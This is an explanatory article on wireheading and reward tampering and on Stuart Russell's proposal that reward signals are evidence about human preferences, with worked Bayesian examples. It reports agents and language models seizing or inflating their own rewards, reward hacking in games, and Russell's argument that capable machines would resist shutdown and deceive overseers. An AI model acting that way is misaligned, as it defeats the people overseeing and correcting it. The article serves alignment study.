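# Human preferences as an objective outside an AI's control, with every signal treated as evidence

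## Rewards, objectives and agents that interfere with their own reward

The objective of an artificial agent is whatever its choices serve to maximise. Usually a designer fixes the objective in advance, as a score to raise or a goal to reach, and the agent searches for actions that promote it. Some researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, instead favour making the objective what people actually prefer. The agent cannot alter this objective, and rewards, commands and corrections count only as evidence about it. One motive for this arrangement is that an agent that maximises the reward it receives has a reason to take control of that reward.

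### The reinforcement learning loop

In reinforcement learning, a program called the *agent* learns by trial and error. The *state* is the condition of the world at a given moment, and an *action* is something the agent can do in that state. Each action moves the world to a new state, perhaps with some randomness, and the agent then receives a number, the *reward signal*. The *reward function* is the rule that assigns a number to each state. As the cycle repeats, the agent adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward.

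*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses a small grid as its example. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds around by walking into them. Part of the grid is a goal area, and the reward at every step is the number of diamonds in that area minus the number of rocks. In a ten-step run, an agent that gets one diamond into the area at step four and leaves it there collects a total of 7. If it takes until step eight, it collects 3. Pushing a rock into the area as well brings the reward back to zero from then on. Nobody has to tell the agent which route to take, because a shorter route earns more reward.

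Results are often uncertain, so agents rank actions by *expected value*, the average value of the possible results, weighted by probability. If a chess move leads to a win (reward 1) with probability 0.7 and a loss (reward −1) with probability 0.3, its expected reward is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

A *utility function* also assigns a number to each state, but the agent applies the function itself, to its own predictions of how the world will turn out, and needs no outside signal. With a reward, a person or a separate program works out the number and sends it to the agent, which pursues whatever it receives.

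### A chess player with two ways to score

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate how an agent can interfere with its own reward, using an agent that plays chess for a reward of 1 per win and −1 per loss. A moderately capable agent can raise its reward only by playing well. A sufficiently capable one can also alter its reward sensor so that the sensor always reports 1. In their model, a judge looks at the board and issues an honest reward, which reaches the agent through a function that normally leaves it unchanged. Once the agent has altered the sensor, the function returns 1 whatever the judge issued, and the agent sees only the function's output.

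*Tampering* means changing the source, channel or processing of a signal so that it no longer reflects the true objective, which is what the agent is meant to maximise. When an agent tampers with its own reward, this is commonly called *wireheading*. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) traces the name to a 1954 experiment in which a rat pushed a bar that sent current through a wire into the reward centre of its brain.

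Two formulas capture the contrast. Write P(s | a) for the agent's probability that action a leads to state s, and P(r | s) for its probability of receiving reward r in that state. A reward agent gives an action the value

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × P(r | s) × r, summed over all states s and rewards r.

A utility agent with utility function u gives it the value

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(s), summed over all states s.

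The move above is worth 0.4 to either agent. Suppose that stopping the game to rewire the sensor is certain to make the sensor read 1 and leave the board undecided, a position the judge would score 0. The reward agent values rewiring at 1 and does it, while the utility agent values it at 0 and keeps playing. The received reward r does not appear in the second formula, so the utility agent gains nothing by seizing it. Everitt and Hutter compare the difference to Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment about a machine that offers the most pleasant delusions but makes its user useless to the real world, which a reward agent would enter and a utility agent would not.

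### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau stated the problem in general form in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). Their "delusion box" stands for any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs. All input from the outside world passes through the box before reaching the agent. Each of the agent's actions has two parts, a move in the world and a program for the box to run. The initial program leaves the inputs unchanged.

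Suppose a reward agent receives rewards between 0 and 1. Let p be its probability that the box exists, and let m be the average reward it can expect by honest means if the box exists. Using the box is worth at least p, since a working box delivers a steady 1. Leaving it alone is worth at most 1 − p(1 − m), which assumes that honest work earns a full 1 if there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − m), if not sooner. This threshold is two thirds when m is 0.5 and about 0.91 when m is 0.9. Better honest rewards only postpone the switch, because an agent that explores can become nearly certain that the box exists.

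An agent with a goal defined on its observations also uses the delusion box, feeding itself the observations that count as success, and an agent that aims to predict its inputs feeds itself inputs that are easy to predict. Of the four agents that Ring and Orseau examine, only the knowledge-seeking one does not use the box constantly. It tries to rule out as many hypotheses about the world as it can, and observations it fabricated itself would teach it too little. These are idealised agents with unlimited computing power, and Ring and Orseau offer "arguments" more often than proofs. If the environment can also overwrite the agent's program, a reward agent with a delusion box can come to behave exactly like an agent whose sole task is to survive, because its reward is already at the maximum and it only has to protect the program that keeps it there.

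Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, simulated a scaled-down agent of this kind on a grid. The agent searched for a reward dispenser until a "self-modification" tile came within its planning horizon of six steps. It then went straight to the tile, after which every input gave it maximum reward and it did nothing useful again. Its earlier good behaviour had depended on how far ahead it could plan.

The same incentive shows up in language models. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two small models on tasks that included one-sentence news summaries, and had them grade their own answers. When the self-assigned grade served as the reward, one model's reward on the summaries rose to about 0.95 while the measured quality was near 0.05. Training on outside scores brought quality to about 0.20. Part of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence,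 since the self-grades on summaries exceeded quality by about 0.55 even when they didn't affect the reward, compared with 0.92 when they determined it.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which language models had to find a way to interfere with their reward, whereas the previous experiment gave them one. After training on a series of increasingly gameable tasks, the models sometimes rewrote their own reward functions, which nobody had trained them to do. This happened in fewer than one percent of cases, under an artificial curriculum, and retraining did not eliminate it.

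### Tampering and badly written rewards

An agent can also collect unintended reward while every part of the signal works as designed. The standard case is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how researchers trained an agent on the game's score, assuming that a high score meant finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire and hit other boats, but averaged 20 percent more points than human players. The agent never tampered with the scoring. The fault was in the scoring rule itself, which gave points for targets whether or not the boat finished the race.

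Everitt and Hutter's chess agent instead breaks the link between the game and its reward. Everitt and colleagues use the term "reward tampering" only for such interference with the reward process, not for gaming a badly written reward function. They distinguish between changing the reward function itself and corrupting its input. In a second version of their grid, an agent can change the function using two extra squares that set what a diamond and a rock are worth. Each value flips between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on its square, so the best plan for a reward-maximizing agent is to make both worth +1 and then collect everything. A self-driving car would corrupt the input, leaving the function unchanged, if it exploited a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived.

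The remedies also differ. Africa and Ting, who treat wireheading as one kind of "reward hacking", point out that a badly written reward needs a better specification, whereas wireheading needs a design that prevents the agent from gaining control of its reward. Rewriting the chess reward would not help as long as the agent can still reach the sensor.

Some real cases are hard to classify as one or the other. NetHack is a dungeon game, and one of its tasks for AI agents is to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. Dharna and colleagues report that one agent reached an unprecedented success rate of 40 percent without leaving the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mold, which caused hallucinations that changed the appearance of every monster on the screen at each step. Eventually one looked like the Oracle, and the reward function registered success. The agent used only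 legal moves, so one could call this a case of a careless reward function. But it also changed how the display related to the dungeon, which counts as tampering with the input by the test of Everitt and colleagues and is about as close to a delusion box as a real agent has come by accident.

### Utility computed from a model of the world

Utility agents, like all agents, can't see the state of the world directly. If an agent's utility depends only on its observations, it too has an incentive to use the delusion box. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed computing utility in two steps. The agent infers a model of its environment from its history of actions and observations, then applies the utility function to the model. Hibbard uses his dogs as an example. He can't see them, but his mental picture, built from earlier observations, makes him confident that they are resting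 in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He doesn't want delusions that would distort this picture, because he wants the dogs to be well and needs to know how they are.

Hibbard proves that a toy agent would choose not to use the box. Its environment has three on/off variables that follow a fixed pattern, except that at each step one of them has a 1 percent chance of taking the wrong value. The agent observes two of the three and gains utility when it correctly matches the third. It can overwrite its observations at any time, but its model predicts that it would then miss deviations from the pattern as they accumulated. Its guesses about the third variable would get worse, and its expected utility would fall. The result depends largely on the 1 percent chance of deviation, since Hibbard concedes that in a wholly predictable environment, an agent with an accurate model would place no value on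 further observation.

Hibbard also concedes that he has shown this only by example, not for any broad class of agents. A more serious limit is that the designer must write the utility function before the agent has learned the model it will apply to. One of Hibbard's example functions is "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", which works only if the learned model contains something that corresponds to John Smith and his health. Everitt and colleagues add that the function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent may gain utility by adopting beliefs that the function misinterprets.

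### Learning the objective instead of writing it down

A reward is easy to give, because a person can hand it out in proportion to how satisfied they are without defining what satisfies them, but a capable agent can seize control of it. A utility function over states gives the agent no motive to seize a signal, but someone must specify the function correctly in advance, which may be very hard for an aim such as making people happy. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* sets reward agents aside because they may hijack their reward, and studies agents with utility functions over states of affairs instead, so it faces the problem of specifying those functions.

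Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, tried to have both advantages. His *value learner* maximises a utility function that it does not know. It holds a probability for each of many candidates and revises these probabilities in the light of its history, meaning all its actions and observations so far. Its value for an action is

V(a) = Σ P(h | a) × P(u | h) × u(h), summed over all possible future histories h and candidate functions u.

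The agent weights each possible future by how probable its action makes it, and scores that future by the candidate objectives it would then find credible. *value learners and wireheading*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a drone that can bring a sandwich to its owner's workplace or home. Suppose that under one candidate only delivery to the workplace has value, and under the other only delivery to the home. A message from the owner would then give the drone evidence about which candidate is right. A reward of 1 can likewise be evidence about what has value, even though receiving it is worth nothing in itself.

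The agent revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule. For a chess agent that does not know which positions count as wins, the *prior* is the probability it gives each candidate utility function before the judge has scored anything. The *likelihood* is the probability of a particular signal if a given candidate were the true one. For example, a reward of 1 for a position is certain under candidates that count it as a win and impossible under those that count it as a loss. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood and rescaling the results to add up to one gives the *posterior*, the agent's belief after the signal. This shifts probability towards the candidates that made the signal more likely.

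The designer has to supply a prior and a likelihood instead of writing down the right utility function. Everitt and colleagues explain that the agent cannot learn the likelihood from experience, because it never observes the true objective and so cannot check how signals relate to it. A rewired sensor also reports 1, and if the likelihood treats that report like the judge's, the agent will conclude that a ruined game was a win. In a table comparing the designs, Everitt and Hutter enter "Depends" for value learning both for whether it is easy to control and for whether it avoids wireheading.

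## Russell's proposal that a reward signal reports on the objective

Dewey's value learner can be uncertain about any utility function, and its evidence can come from anywhere. In Stuart Russell's narrower proposal, the unknown function is what people prefer, and the evidence is what they do, including giving rewards. Russell set out the idea in talks and an essay from around 2017, then in a book for general readers, and has restated it in several essays since.

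### The standard model

Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, calls the usual way of building AI the "standard model", in which people build a machine that optimises, give it an objective and set it running. The model rests on a definition of machines as intelligent to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives. A route planner, for example, gets a destination and a cost function to minimise, and a reinforcement learner gets a reward function. Outside AI, control engineers similarly minimise deviations from desired behaviour, and statisticians minimise a measure of prediction error.

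These fields offer little guidance on how to choose the objective. The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised the problem in 1960, after seeing a checkers program learn to play far better than its creator. If people cannot interfere effectively with a machine, Wiener wrote, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is "the purpose which we really desire". Russell thinks the standard model worked because machines were stupid and could do little. People who put in the wrong objective had a good chance of being able to switch the machine off, fix it and try again. A more capable machine would resist being switched off and would gather resources. It might even deceive people into thinking they had given it a reasonable objective, to gain time to pursue its real one. These actions would be part of an optimal plan and would not require malice or consciousness.

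Russell's present-day example is the algorithm that picks what social media users see. Its objective is clicks, and it can get more of them by changing users so that they become more predictable. The evidence for this is weaker than the book suggests. In the book, Russell counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences, but in a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he says only that the effect "may be contributing" to polarisation and extremism.

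In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) calls the standard model "a mistake" and traces the error to that definition of intelligence, which people applied first to themselves and then to machines. The definition suits people because they are entitled to pursue their own objectives, but machines have no such entitlement. Russell wants machines to pursue our objectives, which "are in us, and not in the machines".

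### Three principles

In *Human Compatible* the proposal takes the form of three principles:

1. The machine has one objective, which is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. It starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Its ultimate source of information about them is what people do.

Russell means these as a guide for researchers, not as laws for a machine to obey. "Preferences" covers everything a person might care about, however far in the future. Your preference between two possible future lives is whichever you would choose after watching a sufficiently detailed film of each. The 2017 versions used the word "values", but Russell avoids it in the book because people thought he was installing a moral code.

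Under the first principle, the machine places no value on its own existence. It might protect itself to stay useful, or because its owner would not want to pay for repairs. It also doesn't adopt the preferences it learns about. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell describes a robot that watches its owner make coffee every morning. The robot should learn that the owner wants coffee, but it should not start wanting coffee itself.

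Russell said in the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe* that the second principle is "just a statement of fact". It is also the one he credits with the safety benefits.

The third principle ties preferences to human behaviour, which a machine can observe. Russell thinks it is probably meaningless to say that a preference exists if it would make no difference to any choice a person makes or might make. Behaviour includes inaction, requests, permissions, and the objects and institutions that people have built. In slides from 2020, Russell shortened the principle to "Human behavior provides evidence of preferences".

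A command is evidence too. In one of the book's examples, Harriet stops at a petrol station in the desert and sends her robot, Robbie, for coffee. The station has none, so Robbie goes to the nearest town, two hundred miles away, and returns ten days later with the dried-up remains of a cup of coffee. Robbie has treated the command as a goal to achieve no matter what. As evidence, the command suggests that Harriet would like a coffee, other things being equal, and that she believes there is coffee nearby at a price she would pay, since she probably wouldn't have asked otherwise. A robot that drew both conclusions would come back and tell her that the station had no coffee.

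### Reward signals and actual rewards

Russell also treats reward signals as evidence. In *Provably Beneficial AI*, slides for a talk in January 2017, he says the mathematical framework of reinforcement learning is wrong because "reward signals are not actual rewards". A reward signal is a human action that gives information about the true reward, and an agent that hijacks the reward mechanism loses that information. *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI*, a workshop talk he gave the same month, describes the action as one that "provides information not reward".

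In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell raises two objections to having a person send a robot a reward whenever it does well. First, people may be unable to put an accurate number on an outcome, even one they have just experienced. Second, the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that the reward comes from outside the agent's environment, but a real person is part of that environment, so the robot can maximise its reward by modifying the person. Russell concludes that an environment can never supply reward itself, only information about it. Someone who "rewards" a robot has taken the action of choosing a number, which is possibly noisy evidence of what they prefer.

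Russell argues that a robot designed to treat its reward signal as information about the objective "can only be worse off" if it masks the source of that information. It also gains nothing by turning the person into someone easier to please, as long as its task is to maximise that person's original reward function. That condition becomes awkward when people's preferences change for ordinary reasons.

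The book makes the case with AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the world's best players. AlphaGo gets a reward of +1 for a win. It cannot wirehead, because its world is a board with 361 points, and the code that decides who has won is not on the board. Russell then imagines a much more intelligent AlphaGo++ that wonders where its opponent's moves come from. It works out by experiment that it runs on a computer and that other beings exist outside its world. It learns to communicate with them through patterns of stones, and eventually persuades them to reprogram its reward so that it always gets +1.

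According to Russell, wireheading comes from confusing reward signals with actual rewards, which standard reinforcement learning treats as the same thing. The learner should instead be accumulating "brownie points in heaven", and the signal is at best a tally of them. Because the signal "reports on (rather than constitutes) reward accumulation", taking control of it "simply loses information". A rational learner "designed to make this distinction" therefore has an incentive to avoid wireheading.

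The condition in that last quotation matters because Russell's argument is about a learner that already treats rewards as reports. It gives no reason to think that training a machine on rewards would produce such a learner. Russell also assumes that the learner knows what the reports are about. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* disputes this, arguing that an agent may conclude that people were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself, and that no observation can refute this conclusion.

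### Location, uncertainty and evidence

The proposal claims that the objective lies outside the machine, that the machine does not know everything about it, and that signals are evidence about it. Russell usually presents these claims together, but they are separable and play different roles.

If the objective lies outside the machine, in how well things go for Harriet, the machine gains nothing by fixing its sensor at 1. But the machine may still ignore her. If it is certain of her preferences, it will carry on while she jumps up and down shouting that it is about to destroy the world, because to it, in Russell's phrase, "those are just words". This does no harm if its beliefs about her preferences are complete and correct, and Russell accepts the standard model as a special case only for that situation. If those beliefs are wrong, she is no safer than with any other machine that has the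 wrong goal.

Uncertainty about the human's preferences gives the machine a reason to ask her questions, seek her permission and let her switch it off. It is also why hijacking the reward signal "loses information", as Russell puts it. A machine with nothing left to learn would neither gain nor lose by seizing the signal, so it would have no positive reason to keep the signal intact. But uncertainty alone does not prevent hijacking, because an ordinary reward-maximising agent may be very unsure which states its reward function favours and still have a strong reason to rewire the sensor.

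A machine that treats signals as evidence about its objective can reduce its uncertainty by learning from the person who provides them. Russell points out that ordinary reinforcement learning already involves some of this, since the agent learns from each reward how the reward function scores the step it has just taken. But in that setting the reward is also what the agent tries to maximize. Treating the signal as evidence discourages tampering only if the objective is separate from the signal.

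### When uncertainty averages out

Uncertainty about the objective changes nothing unless the machine may learn more. Suppose Robbie gives a probability of 0.6 to Harriet wanting coffee and 0.4 to her wanting tea. The right drink is worth 10 to her and the wrong one 0. If Robbie can find out nothing further, coffee has an expected value of 6 and tea of 4, and Robbie serves coffee. A second robot, certain that coffee is worth 6 and tea 4, would do exactly the same. In general, a machine that is unsure which candidate utility function u is right, and can never find out, acts as though it knew its objective to be the average

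ū(s) = Σ P(u) × u(s), summed over all candidates u.

Russell suggests this is one reason AI researchers paid so little attention to uncertainty about the goal, though they had been working on uncertainty about the state of the world since the 1980s.

Now suppose that Robbie can ask Harriet which drink she prefers, but the interruption subtracts 1 from the value of the result. Her answer settles the matter, so asking is worth 10 − 1 = 9, and Robbie asks. The second robot's values stay at 6 and 4 whatever she answers. Asking would leave it with 6 − 1 = 5, so it pours the coffee without asking. No other fixed pair of values would make it ask first and then let the answer decide. This is why Russell says that the averaging step "is invalid when additional evidence of the true objectives can be acquired", and why the essay describes the main difference between the old model and the new one as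 the flow of information about preferences from people to machines at "run-time", while the machine is operating.

An endnote in *Human Compatible* complicates this a little. Being unsure what Harriet likes is formally the same as being sure that one should give her things she likes but unsure which things those are. The economist John Harsanyi made this move standard in game theory in the 1960s. Russell calls it "just a trick" that moves the uncertainty into the world. Still, it means that a machine with a single fixed objective can behave like Robbie, as long as the objective is "whatever Harriet prefers" and not a list of prices for drinks. Russell's own first principle is a fixed objective of that kind, and his proposal rejects objectives whose content someone has specified beforehand.

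### The constitutive and evidential readings

Russell's distinction concerns rewards that people give to machines. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx applies a similar one to reward in general, including reward signals in human and animal brains. On the *constitutive reading*, the reward an agent receives is itself the thing to maximise. On the *evidential reading*, the reward is only information about something else, which is the thing to maximise.

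De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, starts from the two roles that reward plays in reinforcement learning. One of them is visible in *temporal-difference learning*, in which an agent keeps an estimate V(s) of the long-run reward it can expect from each state. When it moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, it computes the error

δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

and corrects V(s) by that amount. A mouse hears a sound and then finds cheese, with r = 1. If it had expected nothing before or after, δ is 1, and from then on the sound predicts something good. Here r provides the correction. But r is also the target, because V is an estimate of future r and nothing else.

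De Font-Reaulx doubts that any one thing could both drive learning in people and be their objective. If reward is the innate signal produced by rich food, sex or bodily harm, it is simple enough to drive learning, but science and love become mere means of triggering it, and the best possible life would consist of pressing a button that did the same. If reward is instead the achievement of goals acquired in life, such as proving a theorem or seeing one's children flourish, it is hard to explain how anyone acquired those goals, since learning them would already have required a target. De Font-Reaulx therefore separates the roles. The innate signals drive learning by providing evidence about a hidden quantity, "basic value", which the mind tries to estimate and maximise.

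On Russell's proposal, a reward signal is evidence about the objective, much as light on the retina is evidence about how far away a tree is. The person's judgement is about the tree, not the retina. A manufactured reward is then like an optical illusion, which people can discount once they know how it arises. The account also gives the agent a stable target. Suppose someone wants a donut, reads "600 calories" on the label and wants it less. On this view, she keeps the same goal and revises her estimate of the same quantity by reasoning, before receiving any new reward signal.

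In the formal version, a hidden parameter θ fixes the basic value of every step the agent can take. The agent receives observations whose probabilities depend on θ and updates its beliefs about θ by Bayes' rule. Standard reinforcement learning is the special case in which the signal is perfectly accurate and the agent knows it. De Font-Reaulx says that the agent's estimates approach the truth if its model is well specified and its evidence is not systematically misleading. If basic value lies in healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar, the estimates never reach the truth.

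De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as whatever quantity the agent's motivation tracks, and leaves open whether anything in the world corresponds to it. An imagined man called Kurt spends his life maximising holiness, and we can explain everything he does even if nothing is holy. That may be enough for psychology, but it leaves unclear what Kurt's signals are evidence of, because there may be nothing for them to be right or wrong about. Russell's version has less of a problem here, because Harriet exists and does prefer one drink to the other.

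### Byrnes's objection

De Font-Reaulx, posting as paul_dfr, also put the distinction to the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes in the comments on Byrnes's 2025 post *Reward Function Design*. Byrnes was unconvinced, replying that a reward function is whatever occupies the reward-function slot in a given learning algorithm, and that how the trained agent relates to that function is a question for computer science. According to Byrnes, most algorithms will yield an agent that maximises the reward function if the environment is finite, the agent has explored it completely, and time is unlimited. Otherwise "all bets are off", and the agent may not even be aware of the function. Byrnes's post describes one way an agent can depart from the reward function. Agents that plan ahead generally judge their plans by a learned value function, which training shapes to approximate the reward but which diverges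 from it in unfamiliar situations. Byrnes asked who was supposed to be doing the "interpreting", and whether de Font-Reaulx could name an algorithm of each kind.

De Font-Reaulx conceded that "interpretation" was a poor choice of word and offered temporal-difference learning as an example of the constitutive case. The evidential case had no well-known algorithm, but one could be built by having the agent maximise a hidden quantity θ while observing r = θ + ε, where ε is random noise. Some existing Bayesian methods could be adapted to this, and assistance games, in which a machine must learn the payoff it shares with a person, already use similar ideas.

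Byrnes is right about much of this. De Font-Reaulx notes in a talk that the temporal-difference rule has the same form when r is only evidence, so the code for the rule doesn't show which reading applies, and an agent running it would pursue a forged r under either one. The two readings differ only for an agent that represents the objective separately from the signal and models how the objective produces the signal, because only such an agent can treat a signal as unreliable. Russell similarly told 80,000 Hours that two popular kinds of reinforcement learning agent have no representation of their objective and so could never wonder whether it is the wrong one. The evidential reading is mostly false as a description of existing reinforcement learners, and is best taken as a specification for a machine that someone would have to build.

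### People who write their own rewards

John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on the theory of AI alignment, claim that people, too, use feelings of reward as evidence about their own values. Someone who feels pleasure at hurting others may come to suspect that the pleasure is a hardwired response, and so think it less likely to reflect anything they actually value.

A reader objected with a thought experiment in which your brain loses all its reward signals and you receive a controller that can program any new ones you like. You could restore your old excitement at solving problems or invent new responses. But a signal you wrote yourself can't teach you what you value, and if you consult your values to write it, they must already exist somewhere other than in the rewards. A reply compared the brain to a messaging app that loses its database and refills it from a temporary copy. The database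 is still the normal source of the messages, and the brain's stored estimates of value, like the copy, would outlast the rewards for a time. The reply granted that a mind that had never had any values or rewards would have no particular reason to choose one setting over another. A machine of Russell's kind would be better placed, because Harriet's preferences would still exist after it had ruined its own reward channel, and it could learn about them as long as it could observe what she does.

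## How an agent learns the objective from signals

Dewey's value learner uses Bayes' rule to turn signals into beliefs about its objective. Ramachandran and Amir had already used the rule in 2007 to infer a person's reward function from demonstrations of a task. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes their method as "a theoretically simple application of Bayes rule", although an exact calculation is rarely possible in practice.

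### From prior to action

Write P(u) for the agent's prior on a candidate objective u, and P(d | u) for the likelihood of signal d under that candidate. After receiving d, the agent holds the posterior

P(u | d) = P(d | u) × P(u) / Σ P(d | u′) × P(u′), summed over all candidates u′.

Like Dewey's agent, it then scores each action by averaging over the candidates,

V(a) = Σ P(u | d) × P(s | a) × u(s), summed over all candidates u and states s,

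and takes the action with the highest value. When another signal arrives, the posterior serves as the new prior.

If an agent leaves the true objective out of the set it considers, it gives that objective a prior probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. According to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who summarised *Human Compatible* in a newsletter, Russell's answer is that the agent should never give any hypothesis a probability of zero. It could start with fairly simple objectives and widen the set whenever they explain the data badly. Shah thinks this could work in principle but may take too much computation.

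### A model of how people choose

The likelihood depends on how the person behaves. If Harriet always chose what was best for her, a single choice would rule out every objective under which another option was better. A single slip would then rule out the truth. Researchers therefore usually assume that people are *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that they choose better options more often, with a probability that grows exponentially in the options' value:

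P(c | u) = exp(β × u(c)) / Σ exp(β × u(c′)), summed over all available options c′.

The coefficient β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 the choice is random and carries no information. When β is large, the person almost always picks the best option, so each choice strictly constrains the objective.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) offer a justification for this formula in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. Suppose we know only that a person's choices fall short of the best available value by some average amount ε. Many patterns of choice fit that description, and the Boltzmann formula gives the one with the highest entropy, so it adds no further assumptions about the person. A larger ε corresponds to a smaller β. The argument supports the formula when we know nothing else about someone's mistakes, but people often err in predictable directions.

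### A worked example

Harriet prefers either coffee or tea, and Robbie considers the two equally likely. Her preferred drink is worth 1 to her and the other is worth 0. With β = 1, she picks the one she prefers with probability

exp(1) / (exp(1) + exp(0)) = 2.718 / 3.718 = 0.731.

Robbie sees her pick coffee. The likelihood of that is 0.731 if she prefers coffee and 0.269 if she prefers tea, so Robbie's belief that she prefers coffee becomes

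(0.731 × 0.5) / (0.731 × 0.5 + 0.269 × 0.5) = 0.731.

If she picks coffee again, the same calculation with 0.731 as the prior gives 0.881, and a third coffee gives 0.953. Each coffee multiplies the odds in favour of coffee by 2.718, and each tea divides them by the same number. A coffee, a tea and another coffee would therefore leave Robbie's probability at 0.731.

Higher stakes make a choice more informative. If the preferred drink were worth 3 more to Harriet than the other, instead of 1 more, seeing her choose coffee once would raise Robbie's probability that she prefers it to 0.953, because under this model she would rarely get such an important choice wrong.

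The calculation also assumes that the three choices are separate pieces of evidence. If Harriet ordered once and the café's system recorded the order three times, Robbie should stay at 0.731.

### When the agent produces the signal

Now suppose that Harriet orders by pressing a button on a screen, and that Robbie can press it too. Robbie presses "coffee" and the screen shows an order for coffee. Robbie knows where the order came from, so the right likelihood is the probability of seeing the order given Harriet's preference *and* Robbie's own action. That probability is 1 if she prefers coffee and 1 if she prefers tea. The posterior is

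(1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 0.5,

and Robbie has learned nothing. Pressing the button a hundred times would teach it nothing more.

For this to work, Robbie's model must include who or what caused the signal. The Boltzmann formula describes a choice by Harriet, but she made no choice here. If Robbie's model treated every order on the screen as hers, three presses of its own would bring it to a probability of 0.953. An agent whose model omits tampering can therefore still have a reason to tamper. Everitt and colleagues make the likelihood depend on the state of the world and the agent's action as well as on the objective. They warn that a likelihood derived from Boltzmann-rational behaviour does not cover data the agent has corrupted, so the designer has to supply that part of the model too.

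The agent may also be unsure what caused a signal. Suppose Robbie sees an order for coffee on a screen and thinks it equally likely that Harriet placed it or that a fault made the screen show "coffee" whatever she prefers. The probability of seeing this order is then 0.5 × 0.731 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.866 if she prefers coffee and 0.5 × 0.269 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.634 if she prefers tea. Robbie's belief that she prefers coffee therefore rises only to 0.58.

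Everitt and colleagues describe how such an agent would behave in a version of their grid of rocks and diamonds where one square holds a user who knows which objects should count. An agent that knows the user is trustworthy goes to that square as soon as possible, learns the objective and then pursues it. If the grid also contained an untrustworthy source, the agent would not revise its estimate of the objective based on information from that source.

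Everitt and Hutter compare honest learning to looking in a fridge for milk. Deciding to look should not change your belief about whether there is milk, but seeing milk should. Tampering is like deciding to look while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes. Before Harriet chooses, Robbie's belief that she wants coffee is equally likely to rise to 0.731 or fall to 0.269, so the average is 0.5, where it started. If Robbie mistook its own button presses for hers, it could predict that pressing "coffee" would raise its belief to 0.731. An agent that can predict which way an action will shift its beliefs has either overlooked evidence it already has or misjudged how the signal is produced.

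### One formula for many signals

Jeon and colleagues show how to interpret many signals as choices, including ones that look less like a choice than an order for coffee does. They call such a signal a *reward-rational choice*. To interpret one, the designer first works out which options the person was choosing from, even if nobody listed them, and then matches each option to something the robot might do, a step they call "grounding". The Boltzmann formula applies to the behaviour that each option stands for, because an objective can score a robot's behaviour but not a push or a sentence.

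| Signal | What the person chose from | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Two behaviours shown to the person | The behaviour they picked |
| Demonstration | Everything they could have demonstrated | The behaviour they demonstrated |
| Correction | Every push they could have given the robot | The robot's original path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Reward or punishment | +1 or −1 | For +1, what the robot did; for −1, what the person expected it to do |
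| Switching off | Pressing the button or doing nothing | Staying still from then on, or carrying on as planned |
| Instruction | Every instruction they might have given | Any behaviour consistent with the instruction |

A demonstration usually rules out more objectives than a comparison, because the person passed over many alternatives instead of one. But the robot has to guess what those alternatives were. Jeon and colleagues point out that a wrong guess can lead it to infer the wrong objective.

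For reward and punishment, Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded a learner according to how well it did relative to their expectations. Harriet's +1 therefore means Robbie did at least as well as she expected, and −1 means she expected better. If Robbie's behaviour was worth 1 more than she expected and β = 1, she gives +1 with probability 0.731, by the same calculation as for the coffee. Because expectations rise as a robot improves, it may be punished for work that would have earned praise a month earlier. An agent that treated the number as the value of its work would conclude that its work had got worse.

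Instructions are also evidence of what a person wants. A robot that stands still complies with "Do not go into the water". But someone who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so, so a robot that considers the instructions the person did not give will keep moving and avoid the water. The state of a room can be evidence too. If a carpet between two doors is clean and the path around it is well worn, people have probably been avoiding the carpet, and a robot can infer this without seeing anyone walk.

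The agent combines signals by multiplying their likelihoods, with separate options and a separate β for each type of signal. In one of Jeon and colleagues' examples, a robot arm must move efficiently while keeping suitable distances from a person and a table. A designer writes a reward function that works in two training scenes. Many other reward functions fit those scenes equally well, but in two new scenes some of them bring the arm too close to the person or the table. After the designer improves one of the arm's movements and answers one comparison, all the remaining reward functions produce the right movement in all four scenes.

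The type of signal can be informative too. Someone who switches a robot off has decided not to correct or instruct it, which suggests that switching it off was the more suitable response.

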